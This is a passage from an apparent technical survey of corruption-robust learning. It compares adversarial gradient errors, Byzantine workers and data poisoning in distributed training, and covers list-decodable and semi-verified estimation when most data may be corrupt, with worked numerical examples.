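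*A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (Wang and Tan, 2024) applies this budget to a server that averages the gradients of n workers, any or all of which may be corrupt. Here C limits the summed errors of all the workers. For convex losses, corruption adds at most RC/(n√T) to the excess risk, where R is now the largest distance from the best parameter to any point in the search region. This added term goes to zero if C grows more slowly than √T. A constant error at every step makes C grow like √T, and the excess risk then stays above a fixed level.

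Without a bounded search region, ordinary step sizes can give much worse results. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (Gösgens and Van Parys, 2025) considers an adversary that adds errors to exact gradients of length at most G. The paper shows that the standard method, which takes equal steps and averages the parameters, can have an excess risk of C²R/(8G√T). With G = R = 1, T = 10,000 and C = 50, this is 3.1, while the starting point's excess risk is at most 1.

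A simple attack reaches that figure. Suppose the loss rises by 0.25 per unit of distance from its minimum, and the adversary adds an error of 0.5 in the direction opposite to the gradient at every step. The learner then moves away from the minimum as fast as it would otherwise have moved toward it. With the standard step size of 0.01, a learner that starts at the minimum ends 25 away from it. The average parameter is 12.5 away, which gives an excess risk of 3.1.

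Gösgens and Van Parys derive a step-size schedule whose excess risk is at most R(G + C)/√T, or 0.51 here. In this example, its steps are about fifty times smaller than the standard ones until very near the end, so the learner can't drift far. Gösgens and Van Parys also prove that methods that only move against the gradients they have received can do hardly any better.

### Saving the budget for the end

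Errors do the most harm at the steps that count most in the final answer, as with the last batch of a split dataset. When the total size of the errors is limited, the best attack in the running example makes each error proportional to the weight of that step's reading in the final guess. The last column of the table assumes C = 10 and T = 10,000.

| Step size | Weight of the reading at step t | Largest shift in the final guess | Example |
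|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | Equal | C/√T | 0.1 |
| 2/(t + 1) | Proportional to t | 1.15C/√T | 0.12 |
| ½ | Doubles with each step | 0.58C | 5.8 |

With a step size of ½, the best attack puts an error of 8.7 into the last step, and a longer run does not protect against it.

Wang and Tan face the same choice of weights for strongly convex losses. Geometrically growing weights quickly remove the effect of a bad starting point, but the corruption term in the bound stays at RC/n. Weights proportional to t reduce that term to order RC/(n√T). Their method starts with geometric weights and switches to weights proportional to t at a time computed in advance.

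However, their bounds for strongly convex losses also contain the constant G²/(2m), where G is the largest slope and m is the strong convexity constant. The excess risk can't exceed this constant anywhere in the search region, so these bounds don't prove that training helps. The comparison of weights still holds because it depends only on how each method adds up the errors.

They also tested a late attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 20 workers, 30 per cent of them corrupt. The adversary used its whole budget in the last 40 of 200 rounds. Accuracy dropped noticeably with plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum, but not with Wang and Tan's method for convex losses. That method returns an average of the parameters from the whole run, most of which date from before the attack, and this may explain much of the result.

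### Random times and chosen times

Some guarantees assume that each step is corrupt with probability ε, independently of everything else, and that the adversary controls only the corrupt steps. Valiant's malicious noise model makes the same assumption about data points.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, show how assuming random corruption times affects the learner's total error, meaning its distance from the truth summed over all steps. This total matters when every estimate along the way is important, as in monitoring a computer network. If the adversary chooses the times, q corruptions can force the total to be at least of order qD, where D is the diameter of the search region. For example, the adversary can corrupt the first q readings, so that the learner has no clean data for q steps and may be off by D/2 at each of them. When the times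 are random and ε is small, most readings are clean from the start, and earlier work that assumed random times avoided this error. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy reject the assumption because real faults tend to cluster, for instance when a machine fails.

Corruption at random times isn't enough to remove the error floor, since corrupted readings also arrive at random under Huber contamination, where the floor remains. To reach the exact optimum, the learner also needs clean gradients that noise can't obscure.

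### When the learner can reach the exact optimum

Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients*, assume that corruption strikes at random times and that every clean gradient is exact. Their learner uses only the direction of each gradient and moves a distance γ/t at step t. A corrupted step can take it at most γ/t further from the minimum. A clean step brings it closer by about cos φ · γ/t or more, where φ is the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line from the minimum to the current parameter. The learner makes progress on average if

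(1 − ε) cos φ > ε,

and its expected squared distance from the minimum is then at most γ²(1 + ln T)/T, which goes to zero.

For a strongly convex loss with κ = β/m, Turan and colleagues show that cos φ is at least 1/κ, so the method works if ε is below 1/(1 + κ), or 9 per cent for κ = 10. This limit is cautious. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex everywhere, a standard inequality gives cos φ ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ), which raises the limit to about 36 per cent for the same κ. For one artificial loss with ten coordinates, Turan and colleagues calculate an exact threshold of 24.03 per cent. In simulations, the method converged when ε was one percentage point below this threshold and moved to the edge of the search region when ε was one point above it.

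In *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems*, Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024) recover the exact regression coefficients using one data point per step. Each response is corrupted with probability ε, in which case an adversary who knows the covariates and the true coefficients can set it to any value. The covariates are always clean, and the clean responses contain no noise. The learner checks only whether its prediction is too high or too low, then adjusts the coefficients by a step whose length shrinks geometrically. Because corruption is random, clean and corrupted points have similar covariates, so on average a clean step helps as much as a corrupted one can hurt. The error therefore falls almost exponentially for any ε below a half. At a half, the adversary could make the corrupted responses fit a different set of coefficients as well as the clean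 responses fit the true ones.

In the running example, both methods amount to moving the guess a set distance towards each reading. If nine readings in ten equal θ exactly, the guess converges to θ, because each clean reading moves it the right way however close it already is. With Gaussian noise, when the guess is near θ, a clean reading moves it the right way only slightly more than half the time. If the other tenth of the readings are all very high, the guess settles about 0.14 above θ.

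Exact gradients aren't enough either if the adversary chooses when to corrupt. With Turan and colleagues' step sizes, corrupting the last tenth of the run pushes the guess about 0.105γ away from θ, however long the run is. In a run of 10,000 steps, the same number of corruptions at random times would give a typical distance of at most 0.032γ. Jeong and colleagues' method is weakest at the start. If the adversary corrupts the first tenth of the responses in a long run, the remaining steps are too short to bring the learner back. Jeong and colleagues say it is an open question how much corruption at chosen times any reasonable streaming method could tolerate. They also note that if the adversary can alter the covariates as well, the known guarantee has an error floor of order ε even when the times are random.

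## Poisoned data compared with arbitrary messages

An adversary that controls the same workers throughout training may only be able to tamper with their data. These workers still follow the training procedure and send whatever gradients the data produces, whereas a Byzantine worker can send any vector in any round.

Poisoned data has two constraints. The adversary must commit to the dataset before training, so it can't respond to other workers' messages. Each message must also be a gradient of the loss at the current parameter. A Byzantine worker can push w up whenever w is above its starting point and down whenever it is below. If the loss is convex, no dataset can do this, because the gradient of a convex loss never falls as w rises. In the running example, a worker whose readings all equal x always pulls the guess towards x, and pulls less as the guess gets closer. Many losses also limit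 the length of the gradient, which in logistic regression is never longer than the covariate vector.

A Byzantine worker can send anything a poisoned worker can, so a guarantee against Byzantine workers also covers poisoned data. That guarantee may be weaker than one designed for poisoned data alone.

### Similar limits on the loss that training minimises

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) argued that the power to poison data and the power to send arbitrary messages are equivalent. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2022 analysis covers only a server that takes a plain average, which offers no protection against either attack.

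*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares poisoned data with arbitrary messages when the server uses a robust rule. Honest workers draw a new sample each round. As before, ζ² limits the average squared distance between their true gradients and the mean of those gradients. The loss must be smooth, and its squared gradient norm must be at least 2m times the excess risk. Every strongly convex loss meets the second condition, as do some nonconvex losses.

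They prove that, under data poisoning, no method of this kind can guarantee an excess risk below order δζ²/m. Worker momentum with a trimmed mean reaches the same order against Byzantine workers. To get within e of the floor, any method needs at least about

(1/n + δ)σ²/(me) + (β/m) ln(1/e)

rounds under poisoning. Their method against Byzantine workers needs β/m times as many rounds for the first term, and they conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for the class of losses they consider.

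The running example shows why poisoned data is enough to produce the floor. Suppose the honest workers' offsets have a standard deviation of at most ζ = 0.5. Nine workers' readings always equal 5, and the tenth's always equal 6.5. The right answer is 5 if the tenth worker is corrupt and about 5.17 if one of the other nine is. The honest workers' standard deviation is within ζ in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.083 in one of them. The corrupted worker only needs a dataset of ordinary-looking readings in either case. It doesn't have to react to anything or send a vector that no data could produce.

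However, the two bounds match only up to constants. For δ = 0.1, this argument gives a lower bound of about 0.014ζ²/m under poisoning, while the proof for Byzantine workers gives an upper bound of about 3.8ζ²/m. Byzantine workers could therefore do anywhere from the same harm as poisoned data to more than two hundred times as much.

### When every worker has some bad data

An adversary may also be able to corrupt part of each worker's data instead of all the data held by a few workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider fixed datasets in which a fraction δ of the workers are fully corrupt and a fraction ε of every other worker's samples are corrupt. Each honest worker takes a trimmed mean of its own samples' gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean of the results. The excess risk then falls to order

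δζ²/m + εσ²/m,

where σ² is now the spread of the gradients within one worker's honest data. They prove that no method can do better, up to constants. The second term has the same form as the floor for a single dataset corrupted once.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that partly poisoned data does less harm when the workers' datasets are very different. If a tenth of all the data is corrupt, the floor is of order 0.1ζ²/m when the corruption is concentrated in a tenth of the workers, and 0.1σ²/m when it is spread evenly. Spreading the corruption therefore does less harm if the workers differ from each other more than the samples within one worker do. In the running example with offsets, ζ² is 0.25 and σ² is 1, so spreading it does more harm and makes the floor about four times as high, ignoring constants.

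### Sensitivity to one training sample

In many training systems, workers reuse a fixed dataset, so the model can fit its training data better than new data. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the honest training data. Two attacks that raise the training loss by the same amount can lead to different losses on new data if one causes a larger gap.

Boudou and colleagues study this gap through uniform stability. A training method is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one honest sample changes the trained model's expected loss on any data point by at most s. The expected generalisation gap is then at most s in either direction. This is because, if one training sample is replaced with a fresh draw, the resulting model was not trained on the original sample, so its loss on that sample is, on average, its loss on new data. The model trained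 with the original sample has a loss on it that differs by at most s. Averaging over all the training samples gives the bound.

The server aggregates messages using smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). It considers every group of (1 − δ)n messages, chooses the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages the messages in that group. This search is infeasible with many workers, but the rule achieves the best possible order of error for the training loss.

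Let G be the greatest possible length of a gradient and N the total number of honest training samples. For a smooth convex loss, after T rounds with step size η, Boudou and colleagues prove that the stability constant is at most

2ηG²T(δ/(1 − δ) + 1/N) under data poisoning, and

2ηG²T(√κ + 1/N) with Byzantine workers.

Here κ measures the accuracy of the aggregation rule, like the coefficient q in the earlier table, but relative to the variance in any one direction. For SMEA, √κ is at most of order √(δ/(1 − δ)) · (1 + δ/(1 − 2δ)).

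The 1/N term is the usual effect of one sample among N, and the δ/(1 − δ) term comes from corruption. With 60 honest workers, each holding 100 samples, and 40 corrupted ones, 1/N is about 0.00017 and δ/(1 − δ) is about 0.67. Collecting more samples per worker shrinks only the 1/N term.

The proof for poisoned data compares two training runs whose data differ in one honest sample. In each round, the groups that SMEA chooses in the two runs share at least (1 − 2δ)n workers. On a smooth convex loss, a small enough gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart, so the shared workers can't widen the difference between the runs. Each group has at most δn workers that are not shared, and each of their gradients has length at most G. This argument fails for Byzantine workers, because a shared worker may send unrelated vectors in the two runs. The proof for Byzantine workers has to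 compare each run with the average of its honest messages and add the two errors.

Poisoned data can still make training very sensitive. Suppose the loss is zw, so that a sample z always has gradient z, and three workers with ten samples each send 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the two closest messages, 0 and 0.99, which gives 0.495. Changing one of the first worker's samples from 0 to −1 lowers its message to −0.1. The closest messages are now −0.1 and −1, which average −0.55, so changing one sample in thirty has reversed the direction of training. Boudou and colleagues generalise this example to show that their bound for poisoned data has the right order.

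### A Byzantine worker that reacts to the change

Their lower bound for Byzantine workers uses the same loss and applies when at least a third of the workers are corrupt. For example, suppose 40 of 100 workers are corrupt and z lies between −1 and 1, so that G = 1. Thirty honest workers hold only 1s and the other thirty hold only −1s. The honest messages then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

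The corrupted workers all send 2.06. A group of these 40 messages and 20 of the honest 1s has a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA chooses it. Its average is 1.71, so w falls by 1.71η per round.

In the second run, one honest sample is 0 instead of 1, so the worker that holds it sends a slightly smaller number. The corrupted workers detect this and switch to an enormous value. SMEA discards their messages, and the server averages the 60 honest ones. That average is close to zero, so w hardly moves. After T rounds, the two runs are about 1.71ηT apart, which exceeds the limit of about 1.33ηT for poisoned data.

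In general, this construction gives a lower bound of order

ηG²T(1 + √(δ/(1 − 2δ))).

With 40 of 100 workers corrupt, √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) is 1.41, compared with 0.67 for poisoned data. The table gives the corruption terms for three cases. Both the comparison and the table leave out constants.

| Corrupted workers out of 100 | Poisoned data | Byzantine, lower bound | Byzantine, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
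| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 | 25 |

If the corrupted share is at least a third and stays a fixed distance below half, the upper and lower bounds for Byzantine workers have the same order. As the share approaches half, both bounds grow without limit, but the upper bound grows faster. The term for poisoned data never exceeds 1.

### Which constraint matters here

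Poisoned data can't reproduce the attack because no dataset produces a gradient of 2.06 when z is at most 1, and because a worker that has committed to its data can't change that data when another worker's sample changes.

In this example, breaking either constraint is enough to exceed the limit of 1.33ηT. Suppose the corrupted workers can react but send only gradients that real data could produce. They send 1 in one run and −1 in the other. In each run, SMEA selects and averages 60 identical messages, and the runs end up 2ηT apart.

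Suppose instead that the corrupted workers can send any number but have to fix it in advance. Each worker holds one sample, and the corrupted workers send 3.11 in every round. The group with 40 corrupted messages and 20 honest 1s has a variance of 0.989, just below the honest workers' variance of 1, so SMEA chooses that group and the average is 2.41. When one honest sample changes from 1 to 0, the honest variance drops to 0.983. SMEA then chooses the honest workers, whose average is about −0.02. The two runs end up about 2.42ηT apart, even though the corrupted workers send the same number in both.

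Only oversized messages can make the gap between the two attacks grow without limit as the corrupted share approaches half. If no message is longer than G, neither is the average, so each run moves at most ηGT and the losses of two runs differ by at most 2ηG²T. When a third or more of the workers are corrupt, poisoned data can cause at least about half of that difference. An adversary that reacts at each iteration but sends messages no longer than G can therefore cause at most about twice the difference that poisoned data can.

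Boudou and colleagues suggest capping the length of the combined gradient, because their attack makes SMEA's output longer than G. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a worker prove it computed its message from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then do no more than a worker with poisoned data, but the server would still need a robust rule to handle the bad data.

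### From sensitivity to the generalisation gap

High sensitivity makes a large generalisation gap possible but doesn't guarantee one. To show that the gap can be larger with Byzantine workers, Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which it is proportional to the sensitivity. Each honest worker has one sample, and all the samples are fixed except one, which is 0 or −G with equal probability. The generalisation gap is then the sensitivity divided by four times the number of honest workers.

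For corrupted shares between a third and a half, the ratio of the gap under a Byzantine attack to the gap under any poisoning attack is at least of order

(1 − δ)/√(δ(1 − 2δ)).

This is 2 when a third of the workers are corrupt, 2.1 at 40 per cent and 5.2 at 49 per cent. The gap is small in this example, 1/240 of the sensitivity with 60 honest workers, because only one worker's data is random.

Boudou and colleagues also simulated this setting over five rounds with 15 workers, one to seven of them corrupted. Under the worst poisoning attack, the gap closely matched their theoretical limit. A tailored Byzantine attack, in which the corrupted workers sent the most extreme value that SMEA would accept, produced a larger gap in every case. The simulation used the linear loss and artificial data from the proofs, so it checks the constants but doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

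It is less clear how much the two powers differ when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt. If the group SMEA chooses includes all the corrupted workers, it must then also contain honest workers from both sides, which limits how extreme the corrupted workers' messages can be. The best lower bound for Byzantine workers in this range is of order δ/(1 − 2δ), less than twice the δ/(1 − δ) for poisoned data. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this bound is tight for gradient descent with SMEA. If so, the powers differ only by a constant factor in this range, as the row for 10 corrupted workers suggests. The simulations also show a clear difference here, but they don't establish whether it is more than a constant factor.

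The separation is also specific to convex losses that aren't strongly convex. For strongly convex losses, the bounds don't grow with T, and Boudou and colleagues don't prove a lower bound for Byzantine workers. Their upper bound for poisoned data has a corruption term of δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 2 when 40 per cent of the workers are corrupt. The corresponding term for Byzantine workers is 2.45, so these bounds don't show a substantial difference.

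This is consistent with the results of Farhadkhani and colleagues. When honest workers draw new samples each round, there is no fixed training set to overfit, and the guarantees for new data are similar whether the adversary poisons data or sends arbitrary messages. For fixed datasets, several earlier experiments found that Byzantine attacks lowered test accuracy more than poisoning attacks such as flipping labels. Boudou and colleagues note that those experiments couldn't show whether Byzantine workers are inherently more harmful or the poisoning attacks were just weak.

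### Choosing new poisoned data at every step

An adversary can sometimes keep supplying new data, for example when a developer keeps updating a model on feedback from its users. It then doesn't have to choose all its data in advance, but the data can still affect the model only through the loss function. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study such an adversary in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. Each data point is corrupt with probability ε, and the adversary sees all of the training so far before choosing a corrupt point's value from an allowed set.

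They bound the long-run average of any harm h(w) that the adversary wants to maximise. Choose any function λ(w), and let B be the largest value of

h(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w)

over all parameters w and all allowed corrupted points, where w′ is the parameter after the next step. The harm at each step is then at most B plus the expected drop in λ. Over a long run these drops cancel, apart from the first and last values of λ, so the average harm is at most B. A better choice of λ gives a tighter bound. Bose and colleagues compute such bounds for mean estimation and linear classification, and use them to choose settings that balance accuracy on clean data against robustness.

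In the running example, the adversary gains little by reacting to the learner's guesses. Suppose the learner takes one reading per step with η = ½, a tenth of the readings are corrupt, and corrupted readings must lie within 3.16 of θ. An adversary that always supplies θ + 3.16 causes an average excess risk of 0.35. Setting λ(w) = ¾(w − θ)² gives an upper bound of 0.41 for any adversary, even one that sees every guess. As the step size shrinks, both figures approach 0.05. The most harmful reading is always either θ − 3.16 or θ + 3.16, so seeing the current guess only helps the adversary choose between them.

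In a neural network, the gradient of a data point can change greatly during training, so data that does harm at one step may do little at another. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares an adversary that sends arbitrary gradients with one that sends images, which the learner processes in the usual way. Both know the current parameters and may add a limited share of corrupted items to every batch. Neither sees the clean batch, but both have other data from the same distribution. The second adversary searches for valid images whose gradients resemble those of a known gradient attack. This search may fail because no image produces the desired gradient.

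The experiments used small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, arbitrary gradients reduced a model to random guessing. Poisoned images could do the same, even when they made up only 1 per cent of each batch, but less reliably. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, arbitrary gradients still made the model useless, while poisoned images only slowed training and lowered the model's best accuracy by a few percentage points. A robust aggregation rule prevented many, but not all, attacks of both kinds. Tighter limits on which images the adversary could use also weakened the poisoning.

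According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks that poisoned a neural network's data once, before training, had only slightly reduced its overall accuracy. This suggests that gradient attacks are severe largely because the attacker can choose again at every step, and that being able to send any vector makes them more reliable. However, the earlier attacks used different setups and often assumed an attacker who knew less about the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

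The result also doesn't apply to the most common form of poisoning, in which an attacker plants data and then has no access to training. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how much harm an attacker could do by choosing new data at only a limited number of steps. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers a tighter restriction on the data itself, allowing the attacker to change only the labels.

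## What must be trusted when most of the data may be corrupted

With few exceptions, the guarantees so far require more than half of the data or the workers to be honest. The learner doesn't know which ones are honest, but it can rely on them being the majority. Without an honest majority, it needs some other reason to prefer one explanation of the data to another.

### The one-half barrier

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 readings in the running example are clean and lie around 5. The adversary copies each of them and adds 100, so the other 500 readings lie around 105. If θ had been 105 and the adversary had subtracted 100 instead, the dataset would look the same. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least 50 in one of the two cases. The adversary could have added a million instead of 100, so the error has no upper limit. With 49 per cent corruption, the clean readings would form the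 larger group, so an estimator could tell which group to use.

The adversary can do this without seeing the clean readings, since it can draw its own from a shifted copy of the true distribution. Knowing how likely each sample is to be corrupt doesn't always help either. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies samples with different, known corruption probabilities, and notes that estimation is in general impossible if every probability is at least a half.

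Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked what a learner can still do when only a fraction α of the samples is clean and α may be far below a half. (Earlier sections used α for the error in a gradient.) They study two goals:

- In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate.
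- In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced, the learner also has a few verified samples that certainly come from the true distribution, and it returns a single answer.

### A case with three clusters

Suppose 300 of 900 readings are clean and lie around 5, while the adversary has placed 300 around 15 and 300 around 25. The average and the median are both about 15, and trimming equally from both ends gives the same answer. If the only assumption is that a third of the readings are clean, a learner can return the list 5, 15, 25. It must include all three values because any of the clusters could be the clean one.

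A single verified reading is enough to choose between the clusters. By Chebyshev's inequality, the reading lies more than 5 from θ with probability at most 4 per cent. If it is 5.8, the learner picks the first cluster, whose average is typically within 0.06 of θ. Without the untrusted readings, the learner would need about 300 verified ones to reach that accuracy.

This adversary made the learner's task easy by keeping its clusters far apart. It could instead have placed its readings within a few units of θ, where they would blend in with the clean ones and shift the average of any cluster the learner found.

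### How the error depends on the clean fraction

Charikar and colleagues' result for means allows for this. The clean data have d dimensions and variance of at most σ² in every direction, and the dataset has at least d/α samples. The adversary sees the clean samples before it adds its own. An efficient algorithm then returns a list of order 1/α candidates, at least one of which is, with high probability, within order

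σ√(ln(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough. If the adversary can also replace clean samples, the error grows by at most a factor of 1/√α.

Choosing from a list of L candidates requires on the order of ln L verified samples. To compare two candidates, the learner projects the verified samples onto the line through both candidates and checks which one the average is closer to. Only the noise along that line matters, so the number of dimensions has no effect. The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of verified samples, so a much longer list needs only a few more.

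Using only k verified samples gives a sampling error of about σ√(d/k). For d = 1,000,000, the table's last column shows the number of verified samples needed to match the list's accuracy without untrusted data. All figures omit constants.

| Clean fraction α | Candidates | Error of the best candidate | Verified samples needed on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.7σ | 361,000 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.3σ | 186,000 |
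| 1/10 | 10 | 5.5σ | 33,000 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 23σ | 1,900 |

Untrusted data is therefore most useful in high dimensions. When d is 1,000 and α is 1/100, two verified samples alone do as well as the best candidate.

A semi-verified method can also produce a list of candidate answers. The learner repeatedly picks k untrusted samples at random, treats them as verified and records the answer. All k are clean with probability α^k, so about (1/α)^k attempts are likely to include one that used only clean samples.

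For convex losses that aren't strongly convex, Charikar and colleagues can confine the answer to a small ellipse, but they can't always narrow it down to a short list of points. With the ellipse, a single verified sample is often enough for a loss that depends on one linear combination of the data, such as the logistic loss. If the parameters lie within distance r of zero, the excess risk is of order rσ/√α, compared with rσ√d for a verified sample without the ellipse. They point out that this bound can still be too weak to be useful. In one linear classification problem, it is of order 1/√α, which is above 1, while setting all the parameters to zero gives a loss of only 0.69.

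### Why the clean samples must form one coherent set

A simple argument by Charikar and colleagues, which ignores computing time, shows why a short list is possible. A set of αn samples is stable if every subset of at least α²n/2 of them has nearly the same mean as the whole set. The argument assumes that the clean samples form a stable set. The learner searches for stable sets that share at most α²n/2 samples with one another, and stops when it can't find any more.

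With 900 readings and α = 1/3, each set has 300 readings and two sets may share at most 50. Five such sets would contain at least 5 × 300 − 10 × 50 = 1,000 different readings, so the learner finds at most four. The clean set must share at least 50 readings with one of them, or the learner would have added it to the collection. The mean of the shared readings is close to the mean of each set, so the two sets' means are close to each other.

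If the readings in a set have variance 1, the mean of any sixth of them is within √5, or about 2.2, of the set's mean. One of the four candidates is therefore within about 4.5 of the clean mean. In general, the shared samples may be only a fraction α/2 of each set, so their mean can be about σ√(2/α) from the set's mean, which is why the error has a factor of 1/√α.

The argument requires a single set of clean samples that describes a single mean. For general losses, Charikar and colleagues, like Sever, need one good set that works at every parameter. Their algorithm gives each sample its own parameter and penalises the spread of these parameters. It then lowers the weight of any sample that fits much worse when its parameter has to be an average of many others. The proof shows that the clean samples never lose more than half their total weight, so it depends on that set staying the same, as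 Sever's proof does.

### If the clean samples can change at every step

In Charikar and colleagues' threat model, the adversary corrupts the dataset once. The rest of this subsection is an inference from their results, not a proven theorem.

Suppose the adversary may choose a new two-thirds of the 900 samples to corrupt before each gradient step. It can corrupt every sample at least once within two steps, so no fixed clean set exists. The learner can still find about three candidate gradients at each step, one of them accurate. With a fixed clean set, it could follow the same 300 samples from step to step, which would leave about three training runs to consider. Without one, it may have to consider every sequence of choices, about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) after 20 steps.

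The structure of the problem can rule out most of these sequences. In the running example, the accurate gradient always points to the same θ, so the list stays short. If the learner receives new data at each step and keeps the samples, it can also pool them into one large dataset, a third of which is clean, and apply Charikar and colleagues' theorem to it. The list may not stay short when the adversary can corrupt samples that were clean before, or when workers send only gradients and the loss has no simple structure that links one step to the next.

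The learner can use verified samples to choose among the candidates at each step by computing the samples' gradients at the current parameter. It then doesn't need to know which untrusted samples were clean earlier. If it uses ten new verified samples per step to avoid reusing data, 20 steps require 200. Each chosen gradient still has an error of order σ/√α, up to a logarithmic factor. For a strongly convex loss, the final parameter is then within a fixed distance of the minimum, by the earlier calculation for inexact gradients. This works only if the adversary can never alter the verified samples.

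### More accurate lists

Even for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error below order √(ln(1/α)). In November 2025, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can be as accurate as the learner likes. For an error of e, a list of length

L = exp( C ln²(1/α)/e² )

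is enough, where C is a constant. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They also prove that no method can do better, apart from the value of C.

The lower bound uses a dataset in which half the points follow a Gaussian centred at zero. If the true mean were 2e along one axis, almost all of the required fraction α of clean points could already be among that half, and the adversary would need to add only a few points far out along that axis. It can do this for an enormous number of axes at once, and each axis gives another plausible mean that the list must cover.

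With α = ¼ and C = 1, an error of 0.5 needs about 2,200 candidates, and an error of 0.1 needs about 10⁸³. The number of verified samples needed is much smaller, of order ln(L)/e², or about 31 for an error of 0.5 and 19,000 for 0.1. In a million dimensions, using verified samples alone would take about 4 million for an error of 0.5 and 100 million for 0.1.

The method is more a theoretical advance than a practical one. Its running time is polynomial in d when α and e are fixed, but the degree of the polynomial is of order ln L, and another term in the running time grows doubly exponentially in ln L. With 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.5, the first term alone is about 10²³, ignoring constants.

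It also relies on knowing the variance exactly. Charikar and colleagues had proved that if the learner knows only an upper bound σ² on the variance in each direction, getting the error below about 0.22σ at α = ¼ requires at least about d/2 verified samples, or about 500,000 when the dimension d is one million.

### The open question about optimal rates

Chen and colleagues cite the best possible accuracy in semi-verified learning as an open question from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who treat semi-verified learning as a special case of unequal corruption. In their model, sample i is corrupt with a known probability λᵢ, which is 0 for verified samples and close to 1 for the rest.

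If every clean point lies within distance r of zero, they show that the smallest achievable mean squared error is of order

r² × min over t of ( 1/N(t) + t² ),

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption probability of at most t. A learner can achieve this by choosing the best t, discarding every sample above it and averaging the rest. Suppose r = 1 and the learner has 100 verified samples and 10,000 others. The verified samples alone give 0.01. If the others are corrupt with probability 5 per cent, using everything lowers this to about 0.0026. If the probability is 30 per cent, using everything gives 0.09, so the learner should discard the 10,000.

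For Gaussian data in d dimensions, d/N(t) replaces 1/N(t), and Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that discarding the less reliable samples is sometimes wasteful. If d = 1,000, α = ¼, 10,000 samples are verified and constants are ignored, the verified samples alone give a squared error of 0.1. Chen and colleagues' method gives about 0.014, but it needs a vast amount of untrusted data. The lower bound is about 0.003, so the best rate remains unknown. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that it is largely unclear whether fast algorithms can reach the optimal rates when corruption varies between samples.

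### Crowds that are mostly unreliable

A majority can be wrong even without an adversary. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a large set of yes-or-no questions. Each reviewer answers r of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable and get each answer wrong with probability p, independently, while the rest may answer in any way and coordinate. The learner also knows the true answers to a few random questions. With enough reviewers, it can recover nearly all the answers if

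α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each reviewer answers ten questions and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, slightly more than one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If reliable reviewers get a tenth of their answers wrong, the figure rises to one in 357.

Any r questions have 2^r possible patterns of answers. The condition ensures that more than 1/2^r of the reviewers give the correct pattern, so at least one other pattern is given by less than 1/2^r of them, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every group of r questions leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers, and the number of verified answers needed to choose among them doesn't depend on the total number of questions. For example, if the reviewers' answers show only that any two questions have the same answer, then the answers are either all yes or all no, and one verified answer is enough to tell which. At α =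 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the unreliable reviewers can make every pattern equally common, leaving no information in the data.

With r = 1 and no mistakes, the condition is α > ½, which is the one-half barrier. Each additional question per reviewer halves the required share of reliable reviewers. This gain depends on the same person being reliable on all r questions. If different people were reliable on each question, the correct pattern might never appear, even if a quarter of the answers to every question were right. The method needs more than n^r reviewers for n questions. For 1,000 questions, that is more than a million reviewers if each answers two questions, and more than 10³⁰ if each answers ten.

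Zeng and Shen study how to train a classifier when the learner can ask many workers to label the same example and can occasionally consult a trusted source. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, with an error rate of at most η on any example. At most a fraction 1 − (1 − η)α of workers can give the same wrong label, so any label with more support must be correct. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, this limit is 80.2 per cent.

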